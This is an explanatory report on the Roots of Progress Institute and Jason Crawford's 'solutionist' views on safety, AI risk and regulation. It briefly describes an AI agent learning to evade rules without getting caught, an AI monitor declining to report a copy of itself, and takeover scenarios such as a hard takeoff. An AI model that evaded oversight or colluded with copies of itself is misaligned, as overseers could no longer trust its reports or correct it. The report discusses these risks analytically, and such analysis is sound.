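# The Roots of Progress Institute and Jason Crawford's view of AI risk

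## The Roots of Progress Institute: history, programs and funding

The Roots of Progress Institute (RPI) is a US nonprofit that promotes the idea that progress in science, technology and industry is good for people and that society can have more of it. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder, started it in 2017 as a blog on the history of technology. RPI now trains writers, holds an annual conference in Berkeley, California, and runs a summer program for high school students. Crawford, its president, often writes about artificial intelligence, which he regards as both a great opportunity and a real risk.

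RPI is part of progress studies, a field and movement concerned with why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, founder of the payments company Stripe, called for such a discipline in a 2019 article. Most early reactions were negative, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*. Critics pointed out that historians already studied progress and that business schools already studied innovation. Alexander thinks these objections failed because progress studies resembles gender studies, where scholarship provides a center for a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want to change things. This description fits RPI, whose programs, apart from Crawford's own writing, exist to train such people and bring them together.

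Four other terms come from the debate over AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where effort does the most good, and it has funded much work on AI risk. The rationalist community is centered on the forum LessWrong, where writers first developed many of the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. RPI has close links to both groups. EA funders supported Crawford's early work, he posts on LessWrong, and the conference takes place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that one attendee described as the work of effective altruists and rationalists.

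### From blog to institute

Crawford came from the technology industry. His personal site lists jobs as an engineering manager at Amazon, Groupon and Flexport, and a startup, Fieldbook, which made a cross between a spreadsheet and a database. The blog began to attract substantial funding in late 2019, a few months after Cowen and Collison's article. In a 2020 issue of his newsletter, The Roots of Progress' *Saturday*, he reported receiving grants from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder (now Coefficient Giving), and from two smaller funds with an interest in existential risk, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He supplemented the grants with part-time consulting for Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global living standards, and gifts from several dozen supporters on Patreon.

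The project became a nonprofit in August 2021, according to the EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress*, which also records a grant from Emergent Ventures, a program Cowen runs. At first the organization existed to support one writer. In 2022, Crawford announced that it would support a wider network of people writing about progress and began looking for a chief executive. On November 30, 2022, he named Heike Larson, whom he had known for many years, to the position (Crawford, 2022, *Announcing the incoming CEO for The Roots of Progress*). The first class of fellows followed in 2023 and the first conference in 2024.

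The Roots of Progress Institute lists nine people on its team. Crawford is founder and president, and Larson is now vice president of programs. Emma McAleavy, who once worked at Microsoft and *The New York Times*, directs "intellectual entrepreneurship", which includes the fellowship. Ben Thomas and Kayla Harris manage events, Jane Erickson directs education, Simone Stolzoff is head of content, Mike Riggs edits, and Yel Alonzo is executive assistant. Cowen and Collison are the two advisors. In December 2025, Crawford (2025) wrote in *2025 in review* that RPI had gone in three years from "a guy and his blog" to a cultural institute, and that he no longer had to run any of its programs. He had spent most of his writing time that year on *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays that MIT Press plans to publish as a book in 2027.

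### Programs

The fellowship, whose full name is the Blog-Building Intensive, is for people who want to write publicly about progress. Fellows work on their writing, hear from established authors and founders, and publish essays. The Roots of Progress Institute (RPI) promotes their work and introduces them to peers and advisors. Applications close around the start of June. The first three cohorts had 74 fellows, and on August 10, 2026 RPI announced a fourth with 41 more, for a total of 115. Fellows write about a wide range of subjects, including AI policy (Anton Leicht) and housing (Ryan Puzycki).

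The conference is RPI's largest program by attendance. It is invitation-only, though anyone may apply for an invitation, and over 350 people came in October 2025. RPI's *Progress Conference 2025* lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, among the keynote speakers. One of the four tracks, "AI Protopia", dealt with AI. Its recorded sessions, collected in RPI's *AI Protopia*, covered AI in government, obstacles to using AI in science, the First Amendment, and how to start a frontier AI lab. Most of this concerns deployment, meaning how to get benefits out of AI and what stands in the way. Leicht, who reported on the track for the magazine Big Think, focused on the friction between AI and slow institutions outside San Francisco.

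RPI gave safety a more visible place in its 2026 conference program. It scheduled the meeting for October 8–11, again at Lighthaven, with about 400 guests. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* lists "Security & Resilience" as one of three tracks, with talks on AI safety, pandemic preparedness, biosecurity, cryptography and supply chains. The organizers described safety as something people achieve deliberately, by accumulating and combining incremental solutions, which is also Crawford's position. A second track covered AI in the physical world, including self-driving cars, delivery drones and humanoid robots. The third covered education, talent and the labor market, including what people will do once intelligence is cheap. The announced speakers included Adam Brown of Google DeepMind; Santi Ruiz of Anthropic; Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the state's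 frontier AI law; and Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on biosecurity.

Most of the attendees Alexander talked to at the 2024 meeting were worried about safety and took seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself. He had expected natural accelerationists, and he warns that his sample may have been skewed. He wrote that most of them "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway, out of some generic loyalty to Progress". Corin Wagen, who runs the chemistry software company Rowan, came away from the following year's meeting surprised at how optimistic the median attendee was about AI in science.

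RPI's online programs are the Progress Forum, where people post and discuss essays, and a Slack group. In 2020, before the institute existed, Crawford worked with the company Higher Ground Education on a program called Progress Studies for Young Scholars. RPI's own first education program, Progress in Medicine, began in June 2026 with 30 high school students, who spent part of the summer learning about the history and future of medicine and careers in the field. At university level, Crawford has mainly acted as a go-between. In March 2025, he asked professors who were teaching progress courses to get in touch and share syllabi.

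### Funding

RPI is a US 501(c)(3) public charity, and Crawford says that most of its support comes from donations. Holdings' directory *Oregon Nonprofits* lists RPI's revenue as $1.9 million, and another directory entry, *Roots of Progress*, lists its total assets as $602,605. Neither gives a year.

US foundations and charities must report their grants to the tax authorities, so part of RPI's income is visible from the donors' side. Grantable's *The Roots of Progress* compiles these filings and finds $677,000 in grants between 2021 and 2024:

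| Funder | Total | Years of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program | $251,000 | 2024 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $215,000 | 2022–2024 |
| Lum Foundation | $100,000 | 2024 |
| Donors Trust | $50,000 | 2021–2022 |
| Digital Harbor Foundation | $25,000 | 2024 |
| Edward Charles Foundation | $20,000 | 2024 |
| Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust | $16,000 | 2021, 2024 |

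Vanguard Charitable, National Philanthropic Trust, Donors Trust and the Morgan Stanley trust all manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into an account and later recommends a charity, and the filing lists the account's manager instead of the donor. These four account for $532,000, or almost 80 percent of the total, so the filings don't show whether people who made their money in AI, or invest in it, have given to RPI. The filings also cover only part of RPI's income. Grants for 2024 come to $472,000, about a quarter of RPI's $1.9 million revenue if that figure is for the same year. The rest probably came from individual gifts, newsletter subscriptions, conference tickets and sponsorships. A regular ticket for 2026 cost $700, which RPI says covers only part of the cost of the event, and sponsorships ranged from $5,000 to $150,000.

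Some of the conference's funding came from organizations that worry about AI. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for the 2025 meeting through its Abundance & Growth Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute — Annual Conference*. The 2025 sponsors also included the Astera Institute, which funds science, and "FLI", presumably the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

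In June 2025 RPI invited writers to pitch essays for "Intelligence Age", a series on future uses of AI in fields such as law, film, finance, education and war. It offered $2 a word for pieces of roughly 2,500 to 3,500 words, or $5,000 to $7,000 each. OpenAI funded the series with a grant. In its call for pitches, *We Want Your Stories About the AI Frontier*, RPI did not give the size of the grant, but said that it would have editorial independence and that OpenAI would neither preview nor vet the stories.

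In the call, RPI also assumed that AI would improve rapidly and become faster and cheaper than people, but would not have "qualitatively superhuman intelligence", meaning that some human could in theory do any single task it did, given enough time. Businesses would have to adapt it to each use, and adoption would be gradual. One reader commented that the grant "raises eyebrows". The reader asked why people at OpenAI were paying for essays that assumed a slower course if they expected much more powerful AI soon, and whether the purpose might be to avoid regulation. The reader conceded that it would also be bad if funders supported only those who agreed with them.

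Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the assumptions, and Crawford had his own reasons for holding views of this kind. Still, they rule out a system far more capable than any human, which is the premise of most arguments for existential risk from AI. Whoever funds it, an essay series based on those assumptions can cover lawyers and film studios at length but can address very little about loss of control. Outsiders can also do little to check how RPI handles such conflicts of interest. Its website names no board members. In its 2021 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, RPI stated that the board sets executive pay, that executives on the board recuse themselves from discussing their own pay, and that RPI does not make its governing documents or conflict-of-interest policy public.

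### Allied organizations

RPI shares people and events with a group of think tanks and magazines, several of which help put on the conference. *Links and short notes, 2025-03-03* (Crawford, 2025) lists RPI's six co-hosts for the 2025 meeting: *Works in Progress*, the Foresight Institute, HumanProgress.org, the Abundance Institute, the Institute for Humane Studies and the Foundation for American Innovation.

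*Works in Progress*, a magazine about progress, has close ties to Stripe, RPI advisor Collison's company. It sponsors the reception for speakers and supporters at Stripe's headquarters on the eve of the conference. The Foresight Institute supports work on emerging technologies. Crawford advises its fellows, and in 2025 he spoke at "d/acc Day" alongside Foresight's head, Allison Duettmann, and Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc proposal is to speed up technologies that favor defense and decentralization. A 2026 copy of RPI's site, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Progress Conference by Roots of Progress*, lists the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and innovation policy, as a conference partner. The think tank's founders, Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, spoke in 2025, as did three of their colleagues, including Santi Ruiz, whom RPI listed under Anthropic a year later.

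Friendships, shared platforms and a common outlook connect these organizations, so it is hard to say which one deserves credit when a policy they all like succeeds.

### Reach and influence

RPI has good evidence that its audience is growing. At the end of 2025 Crawford had more than 55,000 newsletter subscribers, up 68 percent in a year, and more than 40,000 followers on Twitter. The 2025 conference sold out in June, four months ahead, with hundreds of people on a waiting list. Attendees gave it 9.3 out of 10 when the Roots of Progress Institute (2025) asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend. These figures measure reach and satisfaction, and the conference rating comes from people RPI had invited.

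Crawford points to the fellows as evidence of influence. Madeline Hart co-wrote a book on the American defense industry with Palantir's chief technology officer. Three others had recently published opinion pieces in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. Puzycki helped legalize apartment buildings with a single staircase in Austin, Texas, which housing advocates had sought because it makes small buildings easier to design, though the movement for more housing is older than progress studies. After the first conference, Alexander made the more general point that most of the victories people celebrated there had nothing to do with the field, and that people in the solar and self-driving car industries did not know it existed.

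Dean Ball is the fellow who matters most for AI. Crawford credits him with helping to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. From 2022 to 2024, Ball worked on subjects other than AI at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In a 2026 essay titled *2023*, he says he worked out his basic views on AI in 2023 during walks around Stanford. He argued for one of them, that greater intelligence would not by itself let an AI system take over the world, in the first full article of his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, which then had fewer than 50 subscribers. By March 2025 he was inviting congressional staff to AI briefings hosted at the Capitol by the Mercatus Center, Cowen's research center. He then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as an adviser and worked on the plan there.

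By October 2025 Ball had moved to the Foundation for American Innovation. He moderated a panel on AI and government at that month's Progress Conference and wrote an essay on common law and new technology for the Big Think issue that accompanied it. In August 2026 he launched the blog of OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team with the post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). The team studies how to preserve individual rights and agency as AI becomes more powerful. The blog shares its name with the essay series that OpenAI had paid RPI to produce. The team said it chose the name to avoid confusion with another nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

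It is unclear how much of this is due to the fellowship. The program offers practice in writing, publicity and contacts, all of which could have helped a policy writer with a small newsletter. The publicity is documented, since Crawford's March 2025 digest passed on Ball's invitation to congressional staff and quoted him on AI in science. But Crawford does not say in his annual letter which cohort Ball joined or what he gained from it, and Ball begins his own account of his ideas with his walks at Stanford. One of those ideas, which he says he has "written into public policy", is automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel. He derives it from his own argument that better predictions are of little use until someone tests them.

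The evidence shows at most that RPI selected a capable writer and helped more people find him. It is unknown whether he would have reached the White House anyway. A list of successful fellows cannot settle this, because a program that selects promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Comparing fellows with applicants whom RPI narrowly turned down would be a better test.

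## Solutionism: Crawford's argument that safety is part of progress

Crawford's fullest statement of his views is *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he published online as 21 essays between July 2024 and October 2025. MIT Press will publish a revised version as a book, according to The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*. "Techno-humanism" is his name for the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, not good in themselves. His treatment of risk follows from this view. Electricity is good because it helps people, and an electric heater that sets houses on fire harms them, so making the heater safe is also progress.

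In The Roots of Progress' *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford wrote that the progress movement needed a doctrine. He took the idea from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who uses "cultural entrepreneur" for someone who formulates a coherent set of beliefs that followers can share. Crawford had planned to write a comprehensive history first, as evidence for his philosophy, but decided that the doctrine could not wait. He told readers that the manifesto would state a worldview and that making the full case for it would take him another decade or so. For now, its general claims rest on fewer historical cases than he had planned.

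### Alarm without resignation

Crawford was already calling his attitude to problems "solutionism" before he began the book. In *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, a 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he noted that people usually debate progress as optimists or pessimists. Writers such as Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling point to two centuries of gains, and their opponents accuse them of ignoring poverty and the danger of nuclear war. Crawford thinks both attitudes can excuse inaction, because a complacent optimist overlooks the problem and a defeated pessimist assumes nobody can solve it. A solutionist fully acknowledges the problem and looks for a solution.

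His main example is the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world was heading for a shortage of wheat. Population was growing, little good farmland remained to plow, and the Chilean nitrate that farmers used as fertilizer would eventually run out. Crookes urged chemists to find a way to make fertilizer from nitrogen, which makes up almost four-fifths of the air. About a decade later Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in the laboratory, and Carl Bosch developed the reaction into an industrial process that began production in 1913. Much of the world's food now depends on fertilizer made this way.

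The biologist Paul Ehrlich raised a similar alarm in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which opened by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programs. Plant breeders were already developing high-yielding wheat and rice, harvests in Asia rose sharply, and famine on that scale did not occur. Crawford objects to the claim that nothing could prevent the famine, because people who believe that have no reason to look for a remedy. He does not object to raising the alarm, since Crookes raised one too.

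The pair illustrates the attitude well but is weak evidence for it. Crookes could not have known in 1898 that the chemistry would work, and his speech looks wise today partly because it did.

### Why safety counts as progress

The Manifesto's fifth chapter applies this attitude to the harms that technology causes. Crawford argues in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* that a solutionist investigates at the first hint of trouble, instead of waiting until nobody can ignore it. He reasons that safety has to be achieved because it is not the natural state of things, and that safer lives are better lives. He concludes that safety is part of progress, along with speed, cost and power, and that an engineer who makes a machine safer has improved it.

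Crawford then cites the physicist David Deutsch, whose 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he also counts among the forerunners of the progress movement. Deutsch holds that every solution creates new problems. Electric power brought fires, for example, and cars brought smog. Crawford still counts a solution as progress if people are better off with the new problem than with the old one and can solve the new one in turn.

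Drug testing shows what Crawford means by treating speed as only one part of progress. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died from a toxic drug formulation, when companies sometimes sold drugs without testing them for safety. US law required such tests from 1938, but companies still had to know how to do them. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working this out and published guidelines in 1959. The guidelines called for at least three species, one of them not a rodent, with at least 15 to 20 rats of each sex and six dogs at each dose. Researchers were to treat a compound that closely resembled an existing drug as completely new, because small chemical changes can have large effects. Crawford concedes that untested drugs would reach the market faster, but he denies that testing slowed progress, because the goal was health and new drugs were only a means to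 it.

Crawford's argument is partly a matter of definition. If progress includes safety, then safety work cannot be opposed to progress, but a company or regulator still has to decide how many months of testing are enough. Crawford accepts that speed and safety trade off against each other. People can use his definition to decide what to weigh, but not to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is what most disputes over regulation are about.

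Crawford had discussed such tradeoffs in an earlier essay, "Towards a philosophy of safety", which he sent to subscribers in September 2022. He pointed out that designers have to give up safety for speed only when a design is already as good as current technology allows. A new invention can improve both, as the light bulb did when it replaced the oil lamp. He also argued that a society can be too cautious and too reckless at the same time. Airport screening may not be worthwhile, while laboratories do too little to keep pathogens from escaping, because officials respond to dangers the public can picture and neglect rare ones it can't.

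The 2022 essay is also more specific about restrictions than the Manifesto chapter. Crawford rejected a general slowdown of research, but he accepted narrow bans, such as one on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and temporary bans while scientists work out safety procedures. He favored developing protective technology first where possible, for example rapid vaccine platforms before more powerful genetic engineering. He warned that this requires deep expertise and sometimes worldwide coordination.

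Crawford rejects techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Seat belts and air bags made roads safer, but so did driver's licenses and campaigns against drunk driving. He emphasizes engineering because he thinks the usual history is one-sided. It blames technology for problems and credits activists and lawmakers with solving them, which he thinks needlessly makes rivals of technologists and reformers.

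In Crawford's history of smog in Los Angeles, both groups contribute. By 1943 residents were complaining of stinging eyes and coughing. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had earlier used catalysts to refine oil, demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water. A converter for cars needed much more work because it had to survive years of heat and vibration. Carmakers began an intensive research program only after California and the federal government passed clean air laws in the 1960s, which gave them a reason to pay for it. Converters became standard on new cars in 1975, and by the early 1980s emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96 percent from 1960s levels.

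### Fire safety

Fire is Crawford's most detailed example. He covers electrical fires in the Manifesto and the rest of the example in "No silver bullet", a January 2026 essay on his blog The Roots of Progress.

People welcomed electric light partly because it would replace candles and oil lamps, which caused many fires. At first, though, it made the fire problem worse. Insurers lost heavily on buildings they had considered safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s investigators had traced the fires to faulty products and installations, including exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive recalled that petroleum had caused some of the greatest fires of the 1850s, until people learned its properties and wrote rules for using it. He proposed doing the same for electricity.

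The fire insurers sponsored a testing organization, Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its staff measured the copper and insulation in electrical wire, bent and stretched it, and put it in water to see whether current leaked. They tested appliances for misuse as well as normal use. Flames surrounded one toaster, which its maker planned to sell for ten cents, within six minutes. The staff also bought goods on the open market, so that a manufacturer could not pass by sending in one good sample, and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers came to trust the UL label and paid noticeably more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923 UL was labeling more than half a billion items a year.

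UL dealt with one cause of fire. The full list in "No silver bullet" covers several centuries of work:

| Layer | What people changed |
|---|---|
| Fighting fires | Steam and diesel pumps, fire hoses, hydrants with enough water behind them, professional fire departments |
| Raising the alarm | Telegraph, telephone and the 911 system; smoke detectors; automatic sprinklers |
| Reducing open flames | Electric light and heat instead of candles, lamps and stoves; testing of electrical products |
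| Safer construction | Brick, stone and concrete instead of wood; building codes |
| Saving people inside | Enough exits, unlocked doors that open outward, fire-resistant furnishings |

Engineers call this arrangement defense in depth. It uses several imperfect layers so that one failure does not cause disaster. Crawford compares a city that relies on preventing sparks to a row of dominoes that will all fall if someone tips the first one. Building with materials that do not burn is safer. If a fire starts anyway, a sprinkler may put it out, and if the sprinkler fails, people can still leave by an unlocked door. Some of these measures came only after deadly fires. Americans learned the importance of exits from the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which together killed more than 700 people.

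Crawford generalizes from fire and road safety that safety requires prevention and response, using technical and social measures, and that it improves gradually as people combine many partial solutions. He expects the same pattern for AI and biotechnology.

In "How to tame a complex system", another January 2026 essay on The Roots of Progress, Crawford extends the argument to things that nobody can predict or control. Engineers can't forecast the next flood, but they can learn how high a hundred-year flood rises and build the levee higher. Surgeons don't need to know which germs will land on a scalpel, because sterilization will kill them all. Crawford says this approach requires knowing how much the danger varies. People have long experience with floods and germs, but they may have none with a new technology.

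### What the cases can support

Crawford's method is to choose a danger that people have largely overcome, trace how they did it, and generalize. This choice of cases favors his conclusion because it underrepresents dangers that remain unsolved. An example he gave in 2022 had a worse outcome. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, predicted early on that bacteria could become resistant to it, but doctors massively overprescribed antibiotics anyway, and resistance is still a problem. A fairer test would list the dangers that people recognized in 1900, say, and count how many they solved and how long each solution took.

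The history of fire also cannot show how much each layer contributed, because pumps, codes and new building materials spread over some of the same decades. Some may have mattered far more than others. Smog also fits the rule poorly, since Crawford himself calls the catalytic converter the solution to it. The converter needed legislation and electronic engine controls too, but it came closer to a silver bullet than anything in the history of fire.

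In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, Crawford makes a broader argument that does not depend on a few chosen cases. He maintains that over the long run even "blind" optimism would have predicted events better than sober pessimism. People kept finding new oil fields, types of engine and antibiotics, and he argues that luck cannot explain success in such varied areas. He gives two reasons for this success. First, the number of possible solutions is vast. By one estimate there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules, while the largest databases list about 10⁸. Second, people do not have to search at random. A small change to a molecule that works often gives another that works, and scientists who understand why can skip most of the failures. His conclusion is close to Deutsch's view that people can solve any problem given the right knowledge, though he does not cite Deutsch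 here and argues from the historical record and the arithmetic.

This makes it more likely that a solution exists, but gives little indication of when someone will find it. Haber's process arrived in time, but people in Los Angeles lived with smog for more than 30 years before catalytic converters became standard.

### Acting before the disaster

Crawford admits that solutions have often come late. Fires burned people, drugs poisoned them and smog choked them before anyone solved these problems. He thinks the delay was understandable when science was less advanced, and justifiable when infections and other dangers were killing so many people anyway, but he does not want it to continue. He argues that safety work has become more proactive, because people now try harder to predict problems and test new technologies earlier. The first cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, and their drivers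 took no exams. In 1913 the US death rate per vehicle was about 20 times what it is now. By contrast, companies developing self-driving cars have tested them extensively.

Crawford's leading example of foresight is the Asilomar conference, held in California in 1975. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some of them realized that the technique could create dangerous pathogens. They called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and the halt lasted about eight months while they organized the conference. There they agreed on risk levels, with safety procedures for each. The US National Institutes of Health based its official guidelines on their recommendations.

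Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop and take precautions before anyone is hurt. It is less clear whether they prevented a disaster, because the organisms they feared never appeared and might not have appeared even without the rules. Their task was also easier than most because the technique was still a laboratory experiment and no industry depended on it. Crawford mentions a similar meeting in 2015 on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Its participants urged scientists not to edit human embryos intended for pregnancy, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited.

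Crawford also acknowledged in 2022 that foresight has limits. For example, nobody guessed at first that X-rays might be harmful. Beyond a certain point, he wrote, prediction turns into "prophecy", a term he takes from Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. When foresight fails, people have to learn from accidents. This assumes that they survive, which critics dispute for accidents involving the most powerful technologies.

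Crawford gives the main responsibility for preventing harm to the scientists and engineers who create new technology, because they can see its dangers first. The Manifesto's tenth chapter, on The Roots of Progress, makes this responsibility part of a moral ideal whose heroes are the scientist, the inventor and the founder. He gives them a duty to develop technology safely and to keep it out of the wrong hands. He also quotes the novelist Ayn Rand twice on the moral worth of productive work.

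The researchers at Asilomar acted on their own, but in Crawford's other cases much of the pressure came from outside. The insurers who paid for fire damage sponsored UL, and its staff bought goods on the open market instead of taking the manufacturers' samples on trust. Government scientists wrote the guidelines for drug testing, and carmakers cut emissions because the law required it.

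## What Crawford says about AI risk, regulation, growth and work

Crawford applied solutionism to AI in 2023, in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress. Major newspapers had just begun to report on the possibility that AI could kill everyone, which hardly anyone outside the rationalist community had seriously debated a few months earlier. Crawford thinks the debate came late because most people, though ready to believe that AI could be dangerous, did not believe that it would work until they saw a convincing demonstration. He does not attribute the delay to optimism about technology.

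He wrote the essay for people who favor technology and are tempted to dismiss the whole subject. His main argument was that safety work is good in itself. If there were no political fight over AI, he wrote, readers would see that it has risks, as almost any new technology does. Ordinary bugs could cause disasters in software that runs cargo ships, power plants and financial markets, even if no AI system develops goals of its own. He granted that concern for safety has become an obsession in places and that companies use it to keep competitors out, but he wants to reform this culture rather than abolish it.

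Crawford's second argument was that safety is "the only politically viable path". He argued that technologists who dismiss the risks lose credibility with a worried public. He also expected worried people to look for a remedy, and if nobody offers one that lets development continue, governments will adopt one that stops it.

Crawford treated politics as the secondary reason for safety, after the moral one. That order is safer because the moral argument doesn't depend on public worry, whereas a company that cared only about public opinion could stop working on safety once people felt reassured. The two arguments can also favor different measures, since a visible safeguard improves a company's standing even if it doesn't work, while an obscure one may prevent more harm.

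### Four comparisons for AI risk

Crawford's *Four lenses on AI risks*, published by The Roots of Progress on March 28, 2023, sorts the risks by comparing AI with more familiar things. The simplest comparison is with software. All software has bugs, and engineers find some of them only after release. Developers train an AI model instead of designing it, so they understand it poorly and should expect bugs. AI also resembles complex systems such as financial markets, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning.

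An AI system that pursues goals is like a hired agent, whose interests may differ from the employer's. An employee may chase a bonus at the company's expense, and someone taught a set of rules may instead learn how not to get caught. Societies restrain people with laws, reputation and limits on power. Crawford says that, at a minimum, people should give AI no more power than they would give a human and watch it at least as closely.

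The most extreme comparison is between AI and a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species. AI would then be to people what the Western empires were to the societies they conquered, or what humans are to other animals. People keep some animals as pets, farm others, exterminate pests, and drive some species extinct without meaning to.

Crawford gave no probability of extinction in the essay. He wrote that people's level of worry probably depends on whether they find the last kind of scenario far-fetched or obvious, and he did not choose between them. He was a little more definite in a Progress Forum exchange included in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. Babcock asked about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond. Crawford answered that AI safety is a real issue but that such scenarios are highly speculative, though he could not prove that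 one would not happen. In *Draft for comment towards a philosophy of safety*, an early version of his September 2022 essay, he had already written that AI might threaten the human race.

This leaves open how much delay Crawford would accept. People who put the risk at one in a million and people who put it at one in ten can both call it real, but they will disagree about almost every policy.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "safe". *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (Crawford, 2023) proposes four levels of safety for any technology. Crawford puts the most dangerous pathogens and weapons at level 1. He puts airliners and power plants at level 2, because only trained professionals may operate them, and cars and prescription drugs at level 3. On this scale, an AI model could be safe enough for a trained engineer but not for the general public.

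### Partial measures

Crawford ends "No silver bullet", a Roots of Progress essay on fire safety published on January 23, 2026, by criticizing some people in AI safety for rejecting any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that they have good reasons, since half-measures can give people a false sense of security and weaknesses often stay invisible until a disaster. That disaster may be too severe to accept as a way of learning. Crawford still considers this all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive. He wants to adopt every idea that adds some security, and expects the measures to add up as they did against fire.

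The possibility of an unsurvivable disaster weakens Crawford's comparison with fire more than he acknowledges. Cities burned for centuries, but people survived to rebuild them with better materials. Partial measures also add up only if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each miss one failure in ten will together miss about one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they all miss the same failures.

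Crawford had recognized a version of this problem in July 2025, in the Manifesto chapter "The Unlimited Horizon". He proposed that AI systems check each other's work, for example by testing code or looking for errors in a report. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, the online version of the chapter, he warned that a model might not report a copy of itself. If everyone relied on one model, it would be a single point of failure, so he wants people to use many different ones.

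### Approval and its alternatives

Crawford's main objection to regulation is to rules that require an official body to approve something before anyone may use it. In *Who regulates the regulators?* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), he described how this goes wrong. After something terrible happens, the government creates a review process to prevent a repeat, and at first it works. Then there is another disaster, everyone decides the review was too lenient, and officials make it stricter. Nobody loosens it later, because that would look like not caring about safety.

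He begins with institutional review boards, which judge the ethics of medical trials. They were introduced around 1974 after real abuses, including a trial in which doctors injected patients with cancer cells. For almost 25 years the boards were mostly reasonable. In 1998 a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and a federal official, under pressure from Congress, shut down research there and at about a dozen other centers. The surviving institutions hired administrators to make sure nobody broke a rule again. One board wanted patients to read and sign a four-page form in the middle of a heart attack. Crawford quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that the boards save a handful of people a year and kill 10,000 to 100,000 by delaying better treatments.

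Crawford blames incentives for this, not bad officials. Regulators take the blame when something goes wrong, but not when a useful product arrives late, and they get no credit when it succeeds. He considers nuclear power a clear case. If it had kept growing as it did in the 1960s, it would have come to supply roughly as much electricity as the world uses today, but it leveled off at about a tenth of that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that radiation exposure must be "As Low As Reasonably Achievable". In Crawford's reading, regulators consider a safety cost reasonable as long as nuclear power stays about as cheap as other sources. Any saving then gives them room to demand more safety, so nuclear power can never become cheaper than they are. He concedes that the reasons for its rising cost are controversial, and that some other countries apply the same rule more sensibly.

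This reasoning also counts against the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until someone shows it to be safe. Officials who follow it consider the harm from releasing a product too early but ignore the harm from releasing it too late. Crawford does not oppose testing in advance, though, and his own examples are more favorable to approval than his verdict that the model is "broken". From 1938, US drug companies needed approval for a new drug, but approval was automatic if the Food and Drug Administration did not reply within 60 days. The next fifteen years or so were the golden age of antibiotics. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe. Crawford also asks why driver's licenses have not stifled driving, although a license is permission in advance. These cases support a narrower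 conclusion, that approval needs a deadline or some other penalty for delay.

The alternative he discusses most is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In the early twentieth century, new laws made it easier for injured factory workers and their families to get compensation. This gave owners a financial reason to invest in safety, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90 percent. Crawford does not claim that liability solves everything. In *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, a July 2023 episode from the Future of Life Institute, he also discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). Insurance can work like liability, as it did with the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories.

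Liability works for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for a company to pay for. A factory owner, for example, could expect another injury within the year. But no AI developer could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and a developer that knows this has less reason to prevent one.

### Nuclear power or self-driving cars

In the *Plea*, Crawford wrote that the United States did not yet know what it was doing about AI regulation, while he thought the European Union heavy-handed and Britain deliberately friendly to innovation. The United States might create an agency that demanded proof of safety before it approved any AI system. Microsoft had already called for an agency, and Crawford feared that such a requirement would stall progress for decades, as had happened in nuclear power. Or the government might follow the Department of Transportation's approach to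 self-driving cars, which companies had continued to develop and were deploying cautiously, in small steps.

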